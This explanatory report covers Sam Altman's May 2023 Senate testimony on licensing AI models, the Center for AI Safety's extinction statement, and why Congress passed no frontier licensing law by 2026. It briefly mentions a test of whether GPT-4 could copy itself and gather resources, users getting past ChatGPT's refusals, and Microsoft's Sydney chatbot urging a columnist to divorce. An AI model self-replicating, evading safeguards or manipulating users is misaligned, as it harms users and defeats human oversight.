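# AI Executives' 2023 Calls for Licensing and Warnings of Extinction, and Why No US Law Followed

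## What a licence is, how Congress makes law, and where AI stood in early 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked a US Senate subcommittee to license the most powerful AI models. Two weeks later he and the heads of two rival companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. Senators of both parties said they wanted to write rules. More than three years later Congress had passed no rules of the kind the executives had described, and the companies had built far stronger models. In September 2026 technology executives were again calling for regulation, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the president and Congress as in no hurry to act.

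### What "no US law" means

"No US law followed" here means that, as of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to get a permit before it trains or releases a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. No federal statute puts safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train such models, either. Several bills that would impose such duties were circulating, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final text. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary.

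Congress has passed laws about AI, though. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions inside spending or defence acts. The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, created a federal office, a coordinating committee and an advisory committee, and directed research at the science agencies. Other acts set rules for how agencies buy and use AI. None of them created broad powers to regulate AI or prohibited any use of it.

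Two measures from 2025 come closer. The Take It Down Act, which the president signed on 19 May, makes it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It also gives certain websites and apps a year to set up a process for removing such images on request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The act imposes duties on people who publish these images and on platforms that host them, but not on companies for training AI models.

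The other is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which became law that December. It has 37 sections on AI, according to *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University. One section creates a steering committee under the Secretary of Defense to study where AI is heading and what risks it carries, with a report due to Congress by 31 January 2027. The section applies mainly to the government and not to private companies, according to ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), even though the committee's subject sounds like frontier safety.

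"No US law" also leaves out state laws and presidential actions. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes California and New York statutes that make the largest frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois law that will make them hire independent auditors. Presidents have acted mostly by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that the next president can revoke.

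In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods from foreign hands, against two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it withdrew both models from the public worldwide (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The federal government has therefore stopped the sale of a frontier model, for two weeks, without a licensing statute. It acted case by case under a law written for another purpose, whereas a licensing statute would have set the test in advance and applied it to every developer.

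### Licensing and its alternatives

In most trades, a company may sell a product until somebody shows that it breaks a law or hurts people. Under licensing, the activity is illegal until the government permits it. The applicant has to supply the evidence, and the regulator will refuse a permit if that evidence is poor. It can also revoke a permit later.

US nuclear plants and medicines are regulated this way. A company that wants to run a reactor must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that there is reasonable assurance the plant will not endanger the public, which involves analysing on paper what would happen if a pipe broke or the cooling failed. A drug manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration, through controlled trials in patients, that a drug is safe and effective for its stated use, and the agency can turn the drug down.

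Both regulators also step in before the product is finished. Reactor builders have traditionally needed one permit to build and another to operate, and a drug company must file its plans with the agency before it first tests a new compound in people. A government could likewise require a licence before a company trains an AI model, or only before it releases one, and the evidence needed would be quite different in each case. It would also have to set a threshold above which a model needs a licence, based on either what the model can do or how much computation went into training it.

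Governments have milder tools, and the same two industries supply examples of them.

| Approach | Example | What the company must show | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A medicine's label lists its known side effects | That it has told the truth about what it knows | Nobody in advance; doctors and patients can choose another drug |
| Independent audit | Since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has sent teams to inspect US plants | That the plant meets the inspectors' standards | Nobody; the inspectors can mark a plant down but cannot close it |
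| Liability | Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims that its painkiller Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes | Nothing in advance; the injured person has to prove the harm | Nobody; a court can award money afterwards |
| Voluntary commitment | In September 2020 nine vaccine makers promised to seek approval for Covid-19 vaccines only after large trials | Nothing that a court would enforce | Only the company itself |

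Plant owners fund the Institute, so it is independent of any single plant but not of the industry. The same weakness arises whenever developers choose and pay the people who check them.

These tools combine easily, and a reactor operator is subject to nearly all of them. Licensing differs from the others because a developer must wait until the regulator is satisfied before going ahead. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would require audits and incident reports, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That is a strong power, but it is not a licence, because the developer may go ahead unless the Secretary finds such a risk.

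### How a bill becomes a federal law

A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. This is difficult for AI because no single committee covers it. A licensing agency might fall to the commerce committees, a right to sue to the judiciary committees, and military uses to the armed services committees. Committees also protect their jurisdiction. When House Democrats were weighing a single panel on AI in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it for this reason, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

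The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A hearing produces only a transcript. Most bills get no markup, and those that clear it may still not reach the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

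The leaders of the majority party decide which bills get floor time, which is scarce. In the House, an uncontroversial bill can pass under a shortened procedure that needs two-thirds of the votes, while a contested one needs a simple majority if the leadership lets it come up. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where debate can continue indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. This lets 41 senators block most bills even if a majority supports them, a tactic called the filibuster. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the filibuster and the president's veto among the main limits on what the Democrats who won both chambers in November 2026 can do about AI. A special procedure called budget reconciliation needs only a simple majority, but the Senate limits it to taxes, spending and debt, so an AI safety regime would not qualify.

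The other chamber must then pass the identical text, and the president must sign it. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. All this must happen within one two-year Congress. When that Congress ends, every unfinished bill lapses, and sponsors who want to try again must reintroduce it. Altman testified to the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate and Republicans narrowly controlled the House, so no bill could pass without votes from both parties. The next Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when the AI bills still pending will lapse.

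Members of Congress can get round some of these obstacles by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, usually the defence bill. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT appeared has gone through that bill. This route suits provisions about the Pentagon better than a new regulator for private companies, and even the defence bill is not certain to pass. In mid-November 2026, with the bill for fiscal year 2027 still unfinished, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The AI language that members were then trying to attach concerned chip exports to China and would not have made any developer answerable for the safety of a model.

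Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee in 2023, said at Altman's hearing that the Senate was built to "slow things down" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, official transcript, 2024). He was right. Fewer than 30 of the hundreds of AI bills were enacted, so the failure of any particular one needs little explanation. It is harder to explain why a cause with so many declared supporters did no better than the rest.

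### What developers could and could not show

At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said it could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology had not yet reached the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which can then write essays, answer questions and produce computer code. On 14 March 2023 the company released a stronger model, GPT-4, and reported that it had scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored in the bottom tenth. Federal policy at that point was largely advisory. In January NIST, the government's standards body, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

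Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, check whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and resources without human help. This was an early dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specific harmful thing. The testers found GPT-4 ineffective at the task. OpenAI cautioned in its write-up that the testers had used early versions of the model without further training for the task, and that such training might have changed the result.

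That caution matters for licensing. Engineers who design a reactor choose its parts and can calculate how they will behave. The makers of a language model choose the text, the size of the network and the training method, but training then sets billions of numbers, and nobody in 2023 could work out from them what the model would do. The evidence had to come from testing. A test can catch a model doing something dangerous, but passing only shows that the model behaved safely on the prompts and tools the testers thought of. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had found wordings that got past its refusals.

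A more capable model was even harder to assess before it was trained, because there was nothing to test yet. OpenAI could forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less, but it could not reliably forecast which new abilities would appear at the larger scale. A company applying for a licence to release a finished model could at least submit test results, while one applying for a licence to train its next model could have offered little more than a prediction.

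This gap was still open in 2025, when a Congressional Research Service survey listed making AI systems follow human goals, reliably and at scale, as ongoing research. When White House officials negotiated with Anthropic over the models it had withdrawn in June 2026, they initially wanted a guarantee that nobody could get round its safeguards. Lau and colleagues write that security experts told reporters such a guarantee might be impossible.

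Licensing may still have been workable, because regulators do not require certainty. The nuclear standard is reasonable assurance, and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines with known and sometimes fatal side effects if the benefits are large enough. In 2023, however, there was no agreed method for showing that an AI system met even that lower standard. Some people took this as a reason to wait for the science before setting up a regulator, while others who accepted the same facts took it as a reason to refuse permits until the science existed.

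### The pause letter and the White House meeting

The most public version of the second reading was an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known scientists, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. They wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. They also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm.

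No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, though he agreed with parts of it, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. He objected to the halt, but many of the institutions listed at the end of the letter were compatible with what he would soon propose.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. Harris told them that their companies had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility for the safety of their products. The administration announced $140 million for new AI research institutes, and several developers agreed to open their models to public testing at a hackers' conference that August. The meeting imposed no new legal duties on the companies. Altman appeared before the Senate twelve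 days later.

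## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, planned the hearing as the first of several "intended to write the rules of AI". The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of current AI. The three answered questions under oath for almost three hours. According to the committee's transcript, thirteen senators attended, four of whom were on the full committee but not the subcommittee.

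Blumenthal began by playing a short speech in what sounded like his own voice. A cloning program trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words, which warned of the dangers of unregulated technology. He asked what would have happened if the same voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. He then said he wanted a law that provided transparency, accountability and limits on use. Companies would test their systems and disclose known risks, be legally liable for the harm they caused, and face bans on the most dangerous uses. None of this required a permit, and Altman was the one who brought up licensing.

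### Altman's proposal in three versions

Altman proposed licensing near the end of his opening statement, after telling the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's tools vastly outweighed their risks. He said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was milder, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements" along with incentives for complying with them. Registration only informs the government that a model exists, without giving it the power to stop the model. Altman left out that alternative when he spoke.

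He also wrote that the government should bring together a wide range of experts and organisations to draft the safety standards, testing requirements and disclosure practices, and to keep them up to date. Congress would then not have to write technical rules that soon went out of date, and companies would help write the standards they had to meet.

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full committee, got Altman to endorse licensing more firmly. Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether the tools OpenAI was making should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then suggested an agency that issues a licence "and can take it away", which would give companies a reason to behave because they could lose their business. Altman replied that an agency should clearly have that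 power. But the design was Graham's, and Altman agreed to it only briefly. When Altman began to describe OpenAI's own idea, Graham interrupted him after "We think any".

Altman gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He asked what two or three rules each of them would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could withdraw the licence, and would enforce safety standards. The standards would be based on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as GPT-4's self-copying test, and a model would have to pass specific tests before its release. He also wanted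 audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

This was a complete licensing scheme in outline, but it depended entirely on the tests. Kennedy asked Altman to send them, and Altman promised to. Kennedy then asked again in writing for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before its release. Altman replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* (2023). He enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's own account of the model's risks and what the company had done about them, and described how OpenAI made its decisions. He wrote that new models went through extensive testing, while small changes to old ones got less. A safety board reviewed models likely to have significantly greater or more novel capabilities. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as a refusal rate for a category of risky content, and sometimes it judged whether its understanding of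 the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point.

That is a fair description of how a careful company might decide for itself, but an official could not use it to reject an application. Altman explained that he had nothing firmer to offer because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were still researching standardised tests for dangerous capabilities. He had therefore asked Congress to make release conditional on unfinished tests. This was no reason to delay work on an agency, which would take years to set up anyway, but a statute passed in 2023 would have had to leave the pass mark unspecified.

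It was also unclear whether a licence would cover a model or a company. Altman had told Kennedy that each model would have to pass tests, as new drugs do. In the written reply he instead described duties for "licensees", who might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards, and he included banking among his comparisons. A bank needs a charter to take deposits, but not a new one for every type of savings account. An AI company could hold a similar licence for years without any official ruling on a particular model.

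Altman also varied on when the requirements would apply. In the opening statement the permit covered both development and release. He told Kennedy that a model should pass its tests before release, and later told Hawley that it should meet safety standards "before training". Before training there is no finished model to test, so regulators would have to examine something else, perhaps the developer's security or its forecasts, but no senator asked Altman what he had in mind.

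### IBM's "precision regulation"

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She called this "precision regulation" and gave it four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that posed the greatest risk to people. The government would clearly define those uses. People would know when they were dealing with an AI system and could ask for a human instead. Companies that used AI for high-risk purposes would have to assess its effects, including bias, and attest that they had done so.

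Under such a law, a lender using a language model to judge loan applications would have duties that a novelist using the same model would not. Montgomery pointed out that companies were already legally responsible for discrimination in lending or hiring, whether a person or a program made the decision. She also said that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, took much the same approach, sorting uses by risk and banning a few.

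Graham asked IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, whether the country needed an agency to regulate AI, and she said she did not think so. "I just don't understand how you could say that," he told her, given how transformative everyone agreed AI was. She later explained that existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields, and that waiting for a new body would delay action on harms that were already happening. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators were short of money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could at least imagine the need for a nimble body to monitor AI, she answered "Oh, absolutely." She had also conceded to Graham that some AI tools might need a licence, so IBM's disagreement with Altman was narrower than it had first sounded.

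Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, identified a weakness in Montgomery's proposal to regulate AI by its uses. She said the same model can write a joke and produce material for election fraud, so she did not see how a rule based on uses could tell them apart. A regulator can punish the fraud afterwards, but a list of forbidden uses would not help it decide whether a general-purpose model is safe to release. Altman's proposal addressed that decision. Montgomery's had the advantage that agencies could apply it immediately to products already in use.

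### Marcus's safety review

Marcus agreed with Altman about licensing and a new agency, and told Durbin that the agency should probably be Cabinet-level. He said the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and others could each handle part of the problem, but there were too many risks and too much to keep up with for agencies doing it on the side. He made three proposals to Kennedy. The first was a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any wide release, because if a company is going to put something in front of 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." The second was an agency that would monitor products after release and could order recalls. The third was public money for research into trustworthy AI, because he thought existing methods were bad at producing honest or ethical behaviour and did not want the field simply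 to build bigger versions of them.

A month later, in his *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus described the review in more detail and compared it to clinical trials. A company would submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the benefits of its system outweigh the harms. Outside experts would assess it and could ask for more data or further safeguards. A small release for research would need little more than registration. He also wanted random or periodic audits of training data, paid for by the companies.

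Marcus based his threshold on how many people a product reaches, while Altman based his on what a model can do. Reach is much easier to measure than capability. By common estimates ChatGPT had passed 100 million users early that year, so Marcus's review would have applied to the best-known product discussed at the hearing. It would not have covered a dangerous model that only a few people used or that a company kept inside its own laboratory, the cases in which a test for self-copying would matter most. Marcus accepted that consequence, at least in part, because he wanted research to continue and only mass deployment to wait for a safety case.

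The two men also used the word "licensing" differently. In his written replies, Marcus paired it with watermarking, a hidden mark in a system's output, and said both were meant to let people trace harm to whoever was liable. Licensing in this sense is more like a car's number plate than a permit to run a nuclear reactor. Senators who heard both witnesses endorse a licence could easily think they agreed on more than they did.

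Only Marcus named products that worried him. He said Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model write code and use the internet, frightened him, and that an outside agency should be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks of such programs before anyone released them. He also discussed Sydney, the persona of the chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine in February, which had urged the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Marcus said that if he had run Microsoft, he would have temporarily withdrawn the chatbot. Sydney ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but neither Altman nor any senator took up the example.

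### What Altman said he was afraid of

Blumenthal read a sentence Altman had written years earlier, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman answered about jobs, saying that he expected a significant impact that was hard to predict, that he thought GPT-4 would automate some jobs away entirely, and that he was optimistic about the work that would replace them. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature."

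Marcus told the subcommittee that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to answer. Altman said his worst fear was that the field and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many different ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He did not specify any of these ways or mention extinction, though the sentence Blumenthal had just quoted was about extinction. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley, who questioned him next, followed this up. Kennedy came closest of the senators, with his scenario of a berserk wing of people using AI to kill.

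Altman gave the clearest explanation of what licensing was for when Hirono questioned him. She asked about faked pictures, such as one of Donald Trump under arrest, and he replied that the law could require labels on generated images. She said that this did not take a licensing scheme, and that she could not imagine one that would cover such a vast technology. Altman agreed that labels did not require licensing. He said the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought society should treat that as seriously as other very powerful technologies. Marcus, too, said that long-term risk was not "where we are right now".

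Altman named no existing model that a regulator should refuse to license, and his testimony implied that there was none. When Hawley asked about the pause letter, Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and said it had no plans to do so in the next six months. He added that the company saw nothing that would stop it from training its next model, though he expected that it would sometimes have to stop.

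Congress has usually created regulators in response to damage. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, cited the commission it set up when railroads were overrunning farmers' interests and the one it set up to police Wall Street. After their experience with social media, several senators wanted to create a regulator before it was needed, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Altman was asking for an agency to prevent harm that had not happened, from systems that nobody had built, and he could not say when it might happen. He told Hirono that general intelligence might take a long time. An hour or so later, when Blumenthal asked for final thoughts on his principles, Altman said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal, who had talked to him in private, agreed that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated.

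Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft that morning, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Nothing in the transcript suggests otherwise. But the testimony was a weak basis for a law because it described the danger so loosely that senators could read their existing concerns into it.

### How the senators responded

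Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic. He said he could not recall representatives of large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He added that many senators had built careers on the idea that the economy thrives when the government keeps out of the way.

He and others attributed their interest to what had happened with social media. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and Durbin described it as breathing space for a new industry. In his view, the results were child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", and Coons said that it must not be as late again. Altman told Durbin that he was not happy with the outcome either. But he warned Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota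 against treating chatbots as another kind of social media, saying that a chatbot helps one person write something and the harm comes when it spreads elsewhere. He also told Graham that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

The law firm Pillsbury listed four senators who supported the idea of a federal AI agency that day: Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker. Welch was the firmest, having concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that only a standing commission could. He and Michael Bennet of Colorado were about to reintroduce a bill to create one for digital platforms. Booker compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate. Graham was the only Republican among them. These senators were also the only visitors from the full committee, and none belonged to the subcommittee that was holding the hearings and meant to write the rules.

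The subcommittee's two leaders had doubts about a new agency. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, said that Congress could create ten new agencies but the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" unless it also gave the agencies money and expertise. He could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. But Communications Daily's *Blumenthal, Microsoft President Agreed on Need for AI Licensing* (2023) reported that by September he had agreed with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that a federal agency should license high-risk systems. Hawley thought industries usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

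Hawley proposed a federal right of action, a law that would guarantee anyone harmed by generative AI the right to sue, including in class actions. Altman first asked whether people could not sue already, then said that clearer laws would be a good thing. Marcus thought that litigation was too slow to be enough on its own, since a case can take a decade, and that existing law had gaps, such as having no good way to deal with billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Montgomery favoured holding companies to a standard of reasonable care, which Blumenthal said fitted Hawley's idea.

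Durbin followed this up in writing. In his reply, Altman proposed dividing responsibility among developers, the companies that build on their models, and users, according to what each controls. Under his proposal, a court would consider whether the developer had stated which uses it allowed and had built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had bypassed them. He cautioned that overly strict rules would lead companies to censor their products' output, while overly lax ones would let companies profit at society's expense. In practice, a developer with a usage policy and decent filters would have had a good defence against most claims.

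Much of the questioning concerned harms that could be addressed without a licensing agency. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet sent voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked it for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would pay the artist. Alex Padilla of California asked about languages other than English. Towards the end, Hawley summed up the risks as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections, without mentioning catastrophe. His office's press release that afternoon, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), gave election integrity and company liability as his concerns.

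Some senators also doubted that Congress would handle AI well. Durbin was not sure that it could respond quickly or with enough expertise. Kennedy worried more that it would act too hastily, and told Marcus he was not sure he agreed with an FDA-style review. BNN Bloomberg (2023) said in its report on the hearing that gridlock and heavy lobbying by technology companies had already held up federal rules on data security and on protecting children online. Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then dislike every rule on offer. He sensed that the AI industry was different.

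Pausing AI development had little support. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", as a way to draw attention to the problem. Blumenthal thought a halt would mean burying one's head in the sand while adversaries moved ahead. Booker said nobody would pause because no institution existed that could make them.

### What nobody defined

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that any law would have to define what it regulated and asked him to try. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used to train a model, with a figure that regulators could move, probably down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to draw up. A licensing agency could know the amount of computation before training begins, but that amount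 is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. A capability threshold would suit a permit to release a model but not a permit to train one.

Ossoff pressed Altman for examples of capabilities that would trigger a licence. Altman, who said he would rather have answered later and with more thought, suggested a model that could help create novel biological agents, and one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior" or beliefs. The biological example is a recognisable threshold, but the persuasion example, taken literally, described products already on sale. Altman had told Hawley earlier that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and Marcus had submitted a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. A licence triggered by persuasion might have covered GPT-4,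 although Altman had told Hirono that the scheme was not meant for current models. He was improvising at the hearing, but in his written answers five weeks later he still listed the definition of a covered model as an open question.

He was more definite about who should face lighter rules. He named start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. When Welch asked about the risks of creating an agency, Altman cited the burden on small firms and the chance that China would pull ahead. Marcus added regulatory capture, in which rules appear to address a problem but mostly keep small competitors out. Any of these problems could make a licensing law fail even if it passed, and neither man explained how to write one that avoided them.

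The proposed agency remained largely undefined. Marcus wanted it in the Cabinet and suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point. Altman offered to recommend people to run it and, when Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified, replied that he loved his current job. Nobody proposed a budget or said whether the agency would take over powers from existing regulators. Its influence abroad was equally unclear. Durbin worried that an American agency could do nothing about models from other countries. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and thought that American control over the supply of advanced chips could help persuade other governments to cooperate. Marcus argued that companies would also want common rules, since they could not afford to train a separate model for every country, or for Missouri and California if state rules differed.

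The last gap was in the criteria for refusing a licence. Marcus said a system's benefits should outweigh its harms, and Altman proposed tests with required scores, but neither said how much risk was too much or what an official should do if the tests were inconclusive. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and Altman presented that work as the standard to build on. No senator asked him whether GPT-4 would have received a licence, or on what evidence.

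## The extinction statement of 30 May 2023

Altman did not mention extinction to the senators, but two weeks later he and more than 350 other people signed a one-sentence statement about it. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from AI, published the statement on 30 May 2023. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..."

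### How the statement was made

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. In February 2026 he told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that he had "initiated" it. The Center for AI Safety names itself as the author on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. These claims can both be true if Krueger had the idea and the center drafted the text and gathered the names.

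Krueger told the committee that the risk of extinction had been taboo for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Officials did not take the risk seriously either. A few weeks before the statement, *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described a White House briefing at which a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing.

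In a short preamble to its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety said it aimed to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. A researcher may keep her worries private because she thinks she is alone, and a public list of names can show her that she isn't. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

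Hendrycks kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or about what to do, could all sign. He told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. He said that "people might object to small details" in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He hoped the statement would lead others to think about policies.

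The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It had good reason to check, since pranksters had added false names to the pause letter in March.

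### Who signed and who did not

The heads of the three companies then leading the field all signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and chief technology officer, Mira Murati; Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president.

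The best-known scientists who signed were Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House of Representatives, also signed.

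No leader from Meta signed, as the center noted in its press release. Two weeks later in Paris, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Fortune (2023) reported. He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. He said that people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines, that an AI system would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if developers realised it was unsafe, "you just don't build it."

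That last argument matters most for regulation. LeCun assumed that developers would recognise the danger in time and stop, even if their competitors did not. The testing of GPT-4 gave little assurance that they would recognise it. On whether they would stop, IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* quoted Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that the executives were continuing to build a technology they thought could wipe out humanity "because of competitive pressures". LeCun has not changed his view. By May 2026 he had left Meta and was calling extinction fears "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

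### The sentence as a policy document

The signatories agreed that the world should reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but not by how much. They did not say how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was, or when it might happen, so the statement covers both a terrorist using AI to design a virus and a system that escapes human control. They called reducing the risk a "global priority" but did not say who should do the work. On the day the statement appeared, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it also left out remedies and who should be responsible for them.

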